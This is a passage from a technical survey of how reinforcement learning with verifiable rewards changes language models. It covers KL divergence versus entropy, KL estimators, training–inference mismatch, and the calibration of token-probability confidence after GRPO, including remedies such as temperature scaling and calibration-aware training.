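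Other experiments support a weaker relation between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less KL and less forgetting with GRPO, but the correlation between the two across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. In robot models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs prevented forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and a method that trains few parameters.

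Shenfeld and colleagues did not test entropy as a predictor of forgetting. Their results therefore don't show whether, at the same KL divergence, a model that puts more probability on outputs that were already likely forgets as much as one that shifts probability to different outputs.

### Cross-entropy minus entropy

Write $p$ for the trained model's distribution and $q$ for the base model's. As with masked inputs, the KL divergence splits into two terms:

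$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = H(p,q) - H(p)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, $H(p,q) = -\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$, which measures how unlikely the trained model's choices are under the base model. KL is this term minus the trained model's entropy, so if cross-entropy stays the same, every nat of lost entropy adds a nat of KL. For example, if the base model assigns probability 1/4 to each of four tokens, the cross-entropy is 1.39 nats for any $p$ over those tokens, and KL is 1.39 minus the trained model's entropy.

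Sharpening usually lowers the cross-entropy too, because it moves probability to tokens that were already likely under the base model. Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives 0.940, 0.059 and 0.0007, which leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. Cross-entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.55 and entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.23, so KL is 0.32 nats. If training instead swaps the probabilities of the top two tokens, cross-entropy rises to 1.11 and entropy stays at 0.90, so KL is only 0.21, even though a different token is now the most likely. KL therefore reflects both sharpening and changes in which tokens are favored, and in this example sharpening raises it more.

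| Change to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Entropy of $p$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth power | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.096 |
| Top two swapped | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.051 |
| Fourth power, then swapped | 0.23 | 0.93 | 1.54 | 0.249 |
| Third token removed | 0.64 | 0.11 | infinite | 0.036 |

*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading KL together with entropy. It interprets rising KL with falling entropy as concentration on fewer responses, and rising KL with stable entropy as a shift in what the model prefers. The paper's experiment trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. KL rose and entropy fell in every run, most strongly in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat and least in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The runs therefore show different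 degrees of concentration, but none clearly shows a shift at stable entropy.

Entropy also can't rule out a change of preference alongside the concentration. The first and third rows of the table have the same entropy, but only the third has a new favourite token. If a model only sharpens, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ cannot exceed $-\log q(v^*)$, where $v^*$ is the base model's favourite token. This limit is 0.51 nats in the example, so sharpening alone cannot explain the 0.93 in the third row. A value below the limit is possible with or without a change of preference, as the swap shows.

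### Which model comes first

A KL divergence is an average weighted by its first distribution. $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{base})$, which many papers call reverse KL, therefore gives little weight to tokens that the trained model now rarely produces. $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{trained})$, or forward KL, weights those tokens by their original probability and divides by their new, tiny probability. With a tenth power instead of a fourth, reverse KL rises only to 0.50, close to its ceiling, while forward KL reaches 2.97 and would keep growing at higher powers. If the trained model gives the third token zero probability, reverse KL is 0.11 and forward KL is infinite.

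Reverse KL is more sensitive than forward KL to new behaviour. If the trained model assigns probability 0.5 to a token that the base model gave one in a million, that token alone adds 6.6 nats. To look for lost alternatives, an evaluator needs forward KL, computed on text that the base model wrote, because text from the trained model will rarely include the contexts where the base model would have continued differently.

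*RL's Razor* proves that, under idealized conditions, training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct distribution with the lowest *reverse* KL from the starting model. Its main measurement, however, is *forward* KL, which was the best predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues note that neural networks do not meet all the conditions of the proof. Entropy collapse departs from the idealized result. For example, if the base model gives its two correct responses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, a trained model that keeps both in proportion has a reverse KL of $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$ nats, while one that keeps only the first has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats.

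### Estimating KL from samples

At one position, an evaluator with both models' full output can compute KL exactly. There are far too many possible responses to do the same for whole responses, so the usual method is to sample responses from $p$ and average $\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists the common estimators by their customary names. With $r = q(y)/p(y)$, they are

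$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

The average of $k_1$ is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, but it can be negative on a given batch even though the divergence never is. $k_2$ is never negative, but it is biased. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found it more accurate than $k_1$ with few samples and less accurate with many. $k_3$ is never negative either, and in exact arithmetic it is unbiased if $p$ gives some probability to everything that $q$ does, because the mean of $r$ under $p$ is then 1.

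$k_3$ is known for its low variance, but this holds only when the two models are similar. After entropy collapse, its variance can be high. In the fourth-power example, the third token appears about once in 1,400 samples and contributes almost nothing to the exact KL. But $r$ is 138 for that token, so $k_3$ is 132, and the token accounts for 30 percent of the estimator's expected value. About 93 percent of batches of 100 samples don't contain it, and their estimates average 0.23 instead of the expected 0.32. When a batch contains it once, the estimate is about 1.5.

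Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, observed this problem in GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on preference data to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The standard deviations below are for estimates from a single response per prompt.

| Estimator | Mean KL (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
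| $k_1$ | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| $k_3$ | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Exact KL at each position | 6.76 | 0.11 |

The extreme values came from negative reviews, which were likely before fine-tuning and rare after it. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean of $k_3$ to numerical instability in computing $r$, but the mean could also be low because the samples contained too few of these reviews. The two estimators differ only by the average of $r - 1$, so the gap of 0.48 means that $r$ averaged about 0.52 in the samples instead of 1. This would happen if about half of the base model's probability lay on reviews that the tuned model almost never writes.

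The last row of the table is the paper's own method, called Rao–Blackwellized. It still samples responses, but it computes the KL over the whole vocabulary at each position and sums the results. Its variance is never higher than that of $k_1$, and the estimate cannot be negative. The extra computation is small because the models produce the full distributions anyway.

Long responses make sampling errors worse. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) points out that the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its variance grows with length. Reusing responses from an earlier checkpoint adds another error, because they were not sampled from $p$. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that reweighting whole responses can correct for this in principle, but the weights vary enormously for long responses.

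### Rounding errors and mismatched software

Reinforcement learning systems usually sample responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even with identical weights, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, a problem known as training–inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares both programs on the same checkpoint and text, and finds positions where their most likely tokens differ. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the two stayed above zero throughout a training run in 16-bit arithmetic. After the paper's changes to both programs, their probabilities were bitwise identical.

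This happens because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) models the effect as a small error of at most $\epsilon$ in each logit. To a first approximation, the error in the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ is then at most $2(1-p)\epsilon$. The bound is $0.002\epsilon$ for a token with probability 0.999 and almost $2\epsilon$ for a very rare token. A collapsed model's log-probabilities are therefore accurate for the tokens it writes but much less accurate for those it has stopped writing, which dominate forward KL.

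Such errors can matter when the true change is small. If the logit errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured KL between a model and itself would be up to about 0.00125 nats per token, or about 6 nats over a 5,000-token response.

Sampling settings can cause larger errors than rounding. Some programs report log-probabilities after applying a temperature or after top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the sampler report the distribution it actually drew the token from. For a comparison with the base model, the evaluator should run both models in the same program, on identical tokens, without applying a temperature or top-p sampling. If the evaluator must use two programs, running the same weights through both shows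 how much of the measured KL is error.

Limited precision also affects comparisons of weights. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a 16-bit number format in which many small updates round to no change. With 32-bit numbers, the trained models performed the same, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

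### Comparing the models token by token

An average KL doesn't show where a model changed. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR-trained versions of it, DAPO and SimpleRL. It ran the base model and each trained model on the trained model's responses to AIME 2024 problems, and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their token probabilities at every position. The paper used this measure instead of KL partly because it stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL.

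The few positions that changed matter a great deal. Meng and colleagues generated solutions with the base model but drew the next token from the trained model wherever the two diverged strongly. They also did the reverse.

| Trained model | Text written mainly by | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 | 8.2 | above 25 |
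| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 | 25.5 | below 8.3 |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 | 8.2 | above 44 |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 | 44.8 | below 8.5 |

The replacements made up 4 to 10 percent of the tokens. This is strong evidence that the divergence identifies positions that affect accuracy, but weaker evidence that the model stayed the same elsewhere, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is small for changes where a model is already confident. If a token's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 and its only rival's falls to match, the divergence is 0.003, while forward KL is 0.036. Meng and colleagues also computed the main results after top-p truncation. With a cut-off of 0.9, for example, two models that gave the same token 0.91 and 0.999 would have a divergence of zero. They also checked other cut-offs and estimates of the full distributions.

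*Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay* (2025) found larger relative shifts where the base model's entropy was low, whereas Meng and colleagues found that the positions with little divergence mostly had low entropy. The Activation Replay paper used forward KL, and this choice of measure may help explain the apparent conflict. The two papers also differ in their models and in where they measured, since the Activation Replay paper decoded predictions from the internal layers of models that read images and text.

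Like KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't distinguish sharpening from changed preference. In the three-token example, both divergences are higher for the fourth power than for the swap.

Comparing token rankings separates sharpening from other changes, because sharpening leaves the order of tokens unchanged. Meng and colleagues looked at positions with a divergence above 0.1 and found that training mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible. The trained model's top token was also the base model's top token at only about 30 percent of these positions, but it was among the base model's top three at over 80 percent under DAPO and over 90 percent under SimpleRL. About 5 percent of the new top tokens under DAPO had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none did under SimpleRL.

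The threshold exaggerates the share of reordering, though. If the base model gives its favourite token a probability of 0.8, even total collapse onto that token produces a divergence of only 0.07. At such positions, only reordering can pass the threshold, so the count excludes sharpening. Rankings have the opposite weakness to KL because they miss sharpening altogether, so an evaluator needs both.

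### What temperature can undo

Raising the temperature flattens a distribution, so it might seem to reverse entropy collapse. Suppose training turned the base distribution into a power of itself, $p(v) = q(v)^\alpha / Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ gives

$$p_\tau(v) \propto p(v)^{1/\tau} \propto q(v)^{\alpha/\tau}$$

At $\tau = \alpha$ this is exactly $q$. Conversely, if some temperature turns $p$ back into $q$, then $p$ was proportional to a power of $q$, so the tokens would all lie on one straight line with slope $\alpha$ on a graph of $\log p$ against $\log q$. A single temperature restores the base model only if the slope is the same at every position.

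In the three-token example, a temperature of 4 turns the fourth-power distribution back into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Applied to the third row of the table, it gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which restores the entropy but not the old preference. No temperature can restore a token whose probability is zero. If the trained model gives the third token a probability of one in a million and keeps the other two at 2:1, a temperature of 7.5 restores the third token's old ratio to the first, but it also changes the first two to 0.48 and 0.44, nearly erasing the model's preference between them.

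The theory of reinforcement learning gives little reason to expect a pure power. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) writes the optimum of one common objective as

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1/\tau}\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. Only the first factor is a change of temperature. The second favours correct responses, and flattening the distribution does not remove that preference.

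The formula also applies to whole responses, while the temperature setting acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with A 60 percent of the time and then picks one of ten equally likely endings, and otherwise starts with B, which has only one ending. Squaring the probabilities of the eleven responses and rescaling them reverses the model's preference for A, making B the first token 82 percent of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead squares and rescales the token probabilities at each step, which makes A the first token 69 percent of the time.

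An evaluator can still use temperature to measure how much of the KL is due to changed preference, by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy equals the base model's and then computing KL again. In the first three rows of the table, reverse KL becomes 0, 0.21 and 0.21. In the fourth row no temperature works, because the trained model's distribution covers only two tokens, so its entropy can be at most 0.69 nats, and the base model's was 0.90.

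In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO on mathematics problems and used control experiments to test whether uniform sharpening explains the model's gains. They conclude that it does not explain all of them. A simpler check is to compare the trained model's greedy answers with the base model's. Temperature never changes which token is most likely, so if the answers differ, training must have changed the ranking of tokens by probability somewhere.

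Using a single temperature for the whole model can leave some KL divergence even if training changed no preferences. If training raised the distribution to the fourth power at some positions and left it unchanged at others, any temperature that restores the average entropy will leave the sharpened positions too sharp and make the others too flat. Matching entropy separately at each position avoids this, but it requires the full next-token distributions of both models.

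## Token probabilities as confidence

Evaluators often use a model's own token probabilities to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probability of the letter the model chose. For an open question, they multiply or average the token probabilities of the answer or of the whole response.

### Calibration and discrimination

To check whether confidence matches accuracy, an evaluator sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. The points of a well-calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident model lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

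$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. If $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. (A version for multiple-choice questions adds up the squared errors over all the options and runs from 0 to 2.)

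Suppose a collapsed model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.99. All the answers fall into one bin, and ECE is 0.99 − 0.60 = 0.39. With confidence fixed at 0.99, ECE depends only on accuracy, so getting 90 right would lower it to 0.09 even though confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Replacing each 0.99 with 0.60 brings ECE to zero in the original case and leaves AUROC at 0.5.

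| Confidence in 100 answers, 60 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for all | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 for 50 (45 right), 0.30 for 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Only the last row would help a user decide which answers to trust, but ECE doesn't distinguish it from the row above. An evaluator therefore has to report calibration and discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, as two results. The Brier score reflects both but doesn't show which one is responsible for a poor score.

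Real models come close to the saturated case. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measured three Qwen3 models before and after GRPO on two sets of commonsense questions and two content-moderation tests. In all 24 combinations, accuracy and ECE summed to 97–100 percent, so ECE was nearly equal to the error rate. GRPO lowered ECE in every comparison, which they attribute mostly to the gain in accuracy.

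### Confidence before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 made the problem widely known in 2023. Its reliability diagrams for multiple-choice questions showed that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was clearly worse after post-training. The diagrams don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the other post-training stages.

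Jin and colleagues computed the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, right responses generally had higher values. After GRPO, the values of both groups rose and the gap between them narrowed. The researchers then added fixed entropy terms to the objective, with a coefficient of −0.001 to push entropy down and coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 to push it up. Overconfidence was worst at −0.001, followed by plain GRPO, 0.001 and 0.002. The runs ranked in the same order by depth of entropy collapse. Because the researchers set the coefficient themselves, this is better causal evidence than a correlation across unrelated models, though it comes from four runs of one model.

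Part of the result is automatic, because the average log-probability of a model's own responses has to rise when its token entropy falls. The narrowing gap between right and wrong responses is more informative, but log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so two groups that both approach zero will draw closer together. If right responses move from −0.30 to −0.03 and wrong ones from −0.50 to −0.05, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02, but the order stays the same. Only a measure such as AUROC would show whether the two groups overlap more than before.

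In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) first tested several models on the AMC mathematics competitions and found token-probability ECEs above 0.3 in all of them before any further training. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent, and the ECE of the token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248, so calibration improved after RLVR by that measure. Overconfidence got worse, however. Positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They also report AUROC, which fell from 0.796 to 0.749.

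Some of these numbers are inconsistent. PCE, as the paper defines it, includes only some of the terms in ECE, so it cannot be larger than ECE, but the reported PCE after GRPO is larger. The reported PCE must use a denominator other than the total number of answers. The paper also reports that average confidence on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. With an accuracy of 42.5 percent, this would imply an ECE of at least 0.55, but the reported value is 0.37. The base model's AUROCs on the five benchmarks average 0.776, not the reported 0.796, which would reduce the drop in AUROC from 0.047 to 0.027. The paper is reasonable evidence that GRPO increased confidence in wrong answers, but weak evidence that it made token probabilities worse at ranking answers.

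### What a correctness reward favours

A right-or-wrong reward gives a wrong answer the same score whether the model assigned it a probability of 0.99 or 0.40. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration does not emerge from such a reward and needs training of its own.

The reward is not neutral about the whole distribution, though. Suppose a model cannot tell which of two answers is right, but in cases like this one A is right 70 percent of the time. If the model gives A a probability of $u$ and samples its answer, the expected reward is

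$$0.7u + 0.3(1-u) = 0.3 + 0.4u$$

which is highest at $u = 1$. The honest value of 0.7 earns 0.58 and certainty earns 0.70. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, give the general version of this argument. They contrast the correctness reward with strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score and the log-probability of the right answer, whose expected value is best only at the true probabilities. If every question has a fixed answer and the model can learn all of them, both kinds of training lead to justified certainty. They differ on questions that the model cannot resolve.

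Gao and colleagues trained four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The models wrote a short chain of thought, after which the researchers measured the probability of each option letter. After GRPO, between 60.6 and 68.5 percent of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.99. When the researchers instead optimized the Brier score of the letter probabilities, the share was 0.3 to 1.2 percent. The GRPO runs included a KL penalty toward the initial model, but this evidently did not keep the probabilities from moving close to 1.

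Besides having different rewards, the two methods differ in that GRPO learns from sampled answers, whereas the Brier training adjusts the letter probabilities directly. A control experiment therefore also adjusted the probabilities directly, but used a linear score equivalent to the expected correctness reward. Its readings became saturated too, and in three of four combinations of model and task it ranked answers worse than the Brier training did. This is good evidence that the shape of the reward matters, not just how the training estimates its gradient.

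### Overconfidence from GRPO's normalization

A proper scoring rule doesn't ensure calibrated probabilities if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied events that are partly random. The model states the probability of an event, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average reward is highest when the model states the true probability. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate, a model trained with GRPO still ended up predicting 1 percent for every rate below one half and 99 percent for every rate above it. Bereket and Leskovec also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on cells.

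| Algorithm | Simulation, ECE | Simulation, AUROC | Gene experiments, ECE | Gene experiments, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, doesn't have the problem, and neither do PPO and the version of GRPO without the division. All four algorithms were about equally accurate when the researchers counted any prediction above 0.5 as a yes.

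In a small example, an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half of the predictions in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.9. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.25 higher than 0.7 if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected advantage of predicting 0.9 is −0.08, so training discourages it. Dividing makes the advantages +1 and −1 whether or not the event happens, so the larger loss no longer counts for more than the smaller gain. The expected advantage of 0.9 becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training now favours the overconfident prediction.

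Clipping weakened the contamination detectors, but in the simulation GRPO had the same ECE with ordinary clipping, very tight clipping and no clipping.

The result applies to probabilities the model states when it is rewarded for good forecasts. It does not carry over to the probabilities of answer tokens when the model is rewarded for correctness, because the expected reward itself then favours certainty. Removing the division would leave that incentive in place.

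### Overconfidence from the chain of thought

A chain of thought can push the probability of the answer token close to 1, whatever reward the model was trained with. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", the answer token that follows is almost certain to be B. Its probability then shows how clearly the text points to B, not whether B is right.

Yaldiz and colleagues found this pattern in their Qwen3 models before GRPO. They sampled 64 responses per question on a commonsense dataset and a moderation dataset. In 94.6 to 99.9 percent of the responses, the answer token had a probability above 0.99. They then replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning from a different question that led to a different answer. The models switched to that answer in 92 to 100 percent of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The inserted reasoning had nothing to do with the question,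 so the models were taking their answer from the conclusion of the preceding text.

Yaldiz and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning cannot repair calibration by choosing among sampled responses, since hardly any of them show moderate confidence. It is less certain that the chain of thought saturates confidence without any reinforcement learning, because the "base" models appear to be Qwen3's instruction-tuned releases, whose earlier training probably included some. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning had ECEs of only 3.5 to 11.9 percent, but they answered without a chain of thought, so the difference from GRPO could come from the training or from the missing chain.

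It helps to separate confidence after one chain from confidence before any chain. For a question $x$, an answer $a$ and a chain $r$ that the model samples,

$$p(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\,p(a \mid x, r)\,\big]$$

If 13 of 20 reasoning chains end in A and 7 in B, each with an answer-token probability near 1, the probability of A given the question alone is about 0.65. The individual answer-token probabilities don't reflect this uncertainty.

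In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated this average by sampling 50 responses per question and using the share that gave the most common answer as the confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly. When the same models used a chain of thought on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often led the other answers by only a modest margin. A chain of thought can therefore make the same model look overconfident when confidence is measured by the probability of the answer token, and underconfident when it is measured by agreement between samples.

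The same paper offers some evidence that the training objective matters even without a chain of thought. It compares three versions of Mistral-7B that answered in a single sentence. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the third, which had additional training with direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, the model learns from existing pairs of preferred and rejected responses and doesn't generate its own, so the comparison supports the argument about rewards only indirectly.

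### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling is the usual repair after training. The evaluator takes questions with known answers, finds the temperature that gives the right answers the highest log-probability, and applies it to all later questions. With two options, scaling divides the log-odds by the temperature. A temperature of 11.3 turns 0.99 into 0.60, which is the replacement in the saturated example.

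When there are two options, temperature scaling preserves the order of the answers, so it cannot change accuracy or AUROC (*Lev-3B*, 2026). In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), higher temperatures lowered Gemma-31B's ECE on several datasets of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect but left its AUROC almost unchanged. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for an RLVR model's stated confidences on medical questions was 47.9. It compressed values between 0.5 and 1 into the range 0.50 to 0.62 without changing their order.

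With more than two options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose the options on one question have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, and those on another have 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06. At a temperature of 2, confidence drops to 0.60 on the first question and 0.55 on the second, because the second spreads the lost probability over more alternatives. Such changes could improve the ranking or make it worse.

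In experiments by Gao and colleagues, temperature scaling did not make the confidence of GRPO models as useful as that of models trained on the Brier score. After applying it to every model, the researchers ranked the answers by confidence and accepted them from the top until the error rate reached 20 percent. The share of questions with accepted answers was 12.3 to 38.2 percentage points higher for the Brier-trained models than for the GRPO models. This test uses the correct answers to find the cut-off, which a real user could not do. In a more realistic test, the researchers used separate questions to look for a cut-off that would keep the error rate below 20 percent with a statistical guarantee. They found one in 10 of 12 runs with Brier training and in none of the 12 GRPO runs.

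Yaldiz and colleagues also tried two more flexible corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which map old confidences to new ones using a smooth rising curve and a rising step function, respectively. For the smallest GRPO model, isotonic regression reduced ECE from 12.2 to 4.8 percent on held-out examples from the moderation dataset used for fitting, and from 20.2 to 12.8 percent on a different moderation test. For the largest model, Platt scaling left ECE on the first test unchanged at 10.7 percent. Neither method can assign different confidences to answers that started with the same one.

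No method that sees only the confidence can distinguish equal values, but many saturated values are not exactly equal. With two options, a temperature of 5 turns 0.9999 into 0.86 and 0.99 into 0.71. An interface that rounds both original values to 1.0 removes this difference, so evaluators should rescale the unrounded scores, as *Lev-3B* does.

### Averaging over chains

Averaging the answer probabilities over several chains restores the uncertainty that a single chain hides. For $M$ chains that give an answer the probabilities $u_1, \dots, u_M$, with mean $\bar u$, a standard identity relates the squared error of the mean to the errors of the individual readings:

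$$(\bar u - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(u_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(u_i-\bar u)^2$$

Suppose the right answer has probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 after four chains of thought. The squared errors of these probabilities average 0.245. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.745, which has a squared error of 0.065. The reduction of 0.18 equals the variance of the four probabilities.

The identity also shows that averaging changes nothing when all the chains lead to the same wrong answer, because the variance is then zero. Since RLVR lowered answer entropy in every comparison by Wu and colleagues, averaging will tend to help least where the answers have collapsed furthest. The mathematics results of Nakkiran and colleagues show that the average can be too low. Averaging also requires several times as much computation.

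Gao and colleagues tried to train models to give a good average by applying the Brier score to the mean over four chains instead of to each reading. The readings disagreed more, as the identity predicts, because disagreement now improved the score. The single readings became worse in three of four combinations of model and task, and the average became worse in all four. It seems safer to average the readings of a finished model than to use the average as a training target.

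### Training for calibration

Adding an entropy bonus is the simplest change to training. It reduced overconfidence in Jin and colleagues' runs, but with the larger coefficient, 0.002, entropy rose continuously in the later stages. The bonus also favours uncertainty at every token, whether the response is right or wrong, so there is no particular reason to expect confidence to separate right responses from wrong ones any better.

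Yaldiz and colleagues instead change the loss only at the answer token, and the rest of the response gets the ordinary GRPO update. The extra loss pushes the token's probability toward 1 if the answer is right, and pushes the probabilities of all options toward equality if it is wrong. ECE fell in all 12 comparisons with GRPO, for example from 14.8 to 10.6 percent for the largest model on the commonsense training task. Accuracy rose in eight comparisons and fell in four, by at most 2.7 points. The researchers chose checkpoints using test-set results, which probably makes all of these figures too favorable.

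This loss does not aim at honest probabilities. If the model cannot tell the cases apart and its answers are right with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when the answer token has a probability of

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of options. For $p = 0.7$ the target is 0.85 with two options and 0.76 with five. Some overconfidence would therefore remain even after perfect training.

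Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration push a model's weights in opposite directions. If confident responses are more often right, training for accuracy raises average confidence, but an overconfident model needs lower confidence to be calibrated. However, their derivation holds accuracy fixed in the calibration term, and higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. This happened in their own GRPO run, where expected calibration error (ECE) was lower after training.

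Their remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), leaves the token probabilities alone. The model finishes its answer and then writes a number for its confidence. The reasoning tokens get a reward for correctness and the confidence tokens get a separate one, and a mask keeps each reward from updating the other tokens. For a response with correctness $R$ (1 or 0) from a group with average correctness $\tilde R$, the confidence $c$ earns

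$$-\big|\,c - \big(\lambda \tilde R + (1-\lambda)R\big)\big|$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The group average matters in theory because absolute error is not a proper score. With $\lambda = 0$ and a 70 percent chance of being right, the expected penalty is $0.7(1-c) + 0.3c = 0.7 - 0.4c$, which is smallest at $c = 1$. In the experiments, though, training with the group average alone gave an ECE of 0.209, and training with each response's own correctness alone gave 0.138. Combining them gave 0.128. A likely reason is that the group average is the same for every response to a question and so gives the model no incentive to mark down the wrong ones.

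The next table compares DCPO with two methods that optimize calibration and correctness in the same objective. RLCR adds a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence, and CCGSPG adjusts GRPO's objective using token confidence. The values are averages over the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Source of confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4 | 0.248 |
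| GRPO | Stated number | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| CCGSPG | Token probabilities | 57.6 | 0.230 |
| RLCR | Stated number | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated number | 60.8 | 0.128 |

DCPO kept the accuracy of GRPO and had the lowest ECE. On programming, its accuracy also matched GRPO's, and average ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.175. But DCPO adds a new source of confidence, so its results don't show that an evaluator can trust the model's token probabilities. How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the comparison. Ma and colleagues emphasize AIME 2024, where RLCR scored 32.8 percent and GRPO 40.0. Over all five benchmarks, RLCR was less than one point behind the GRPO model that also stated its confidence. CCGSPG, by contrast with DCPO, acts on token probabilities. It raised their AUROC to 0.815 but lost about three points of accuracy.

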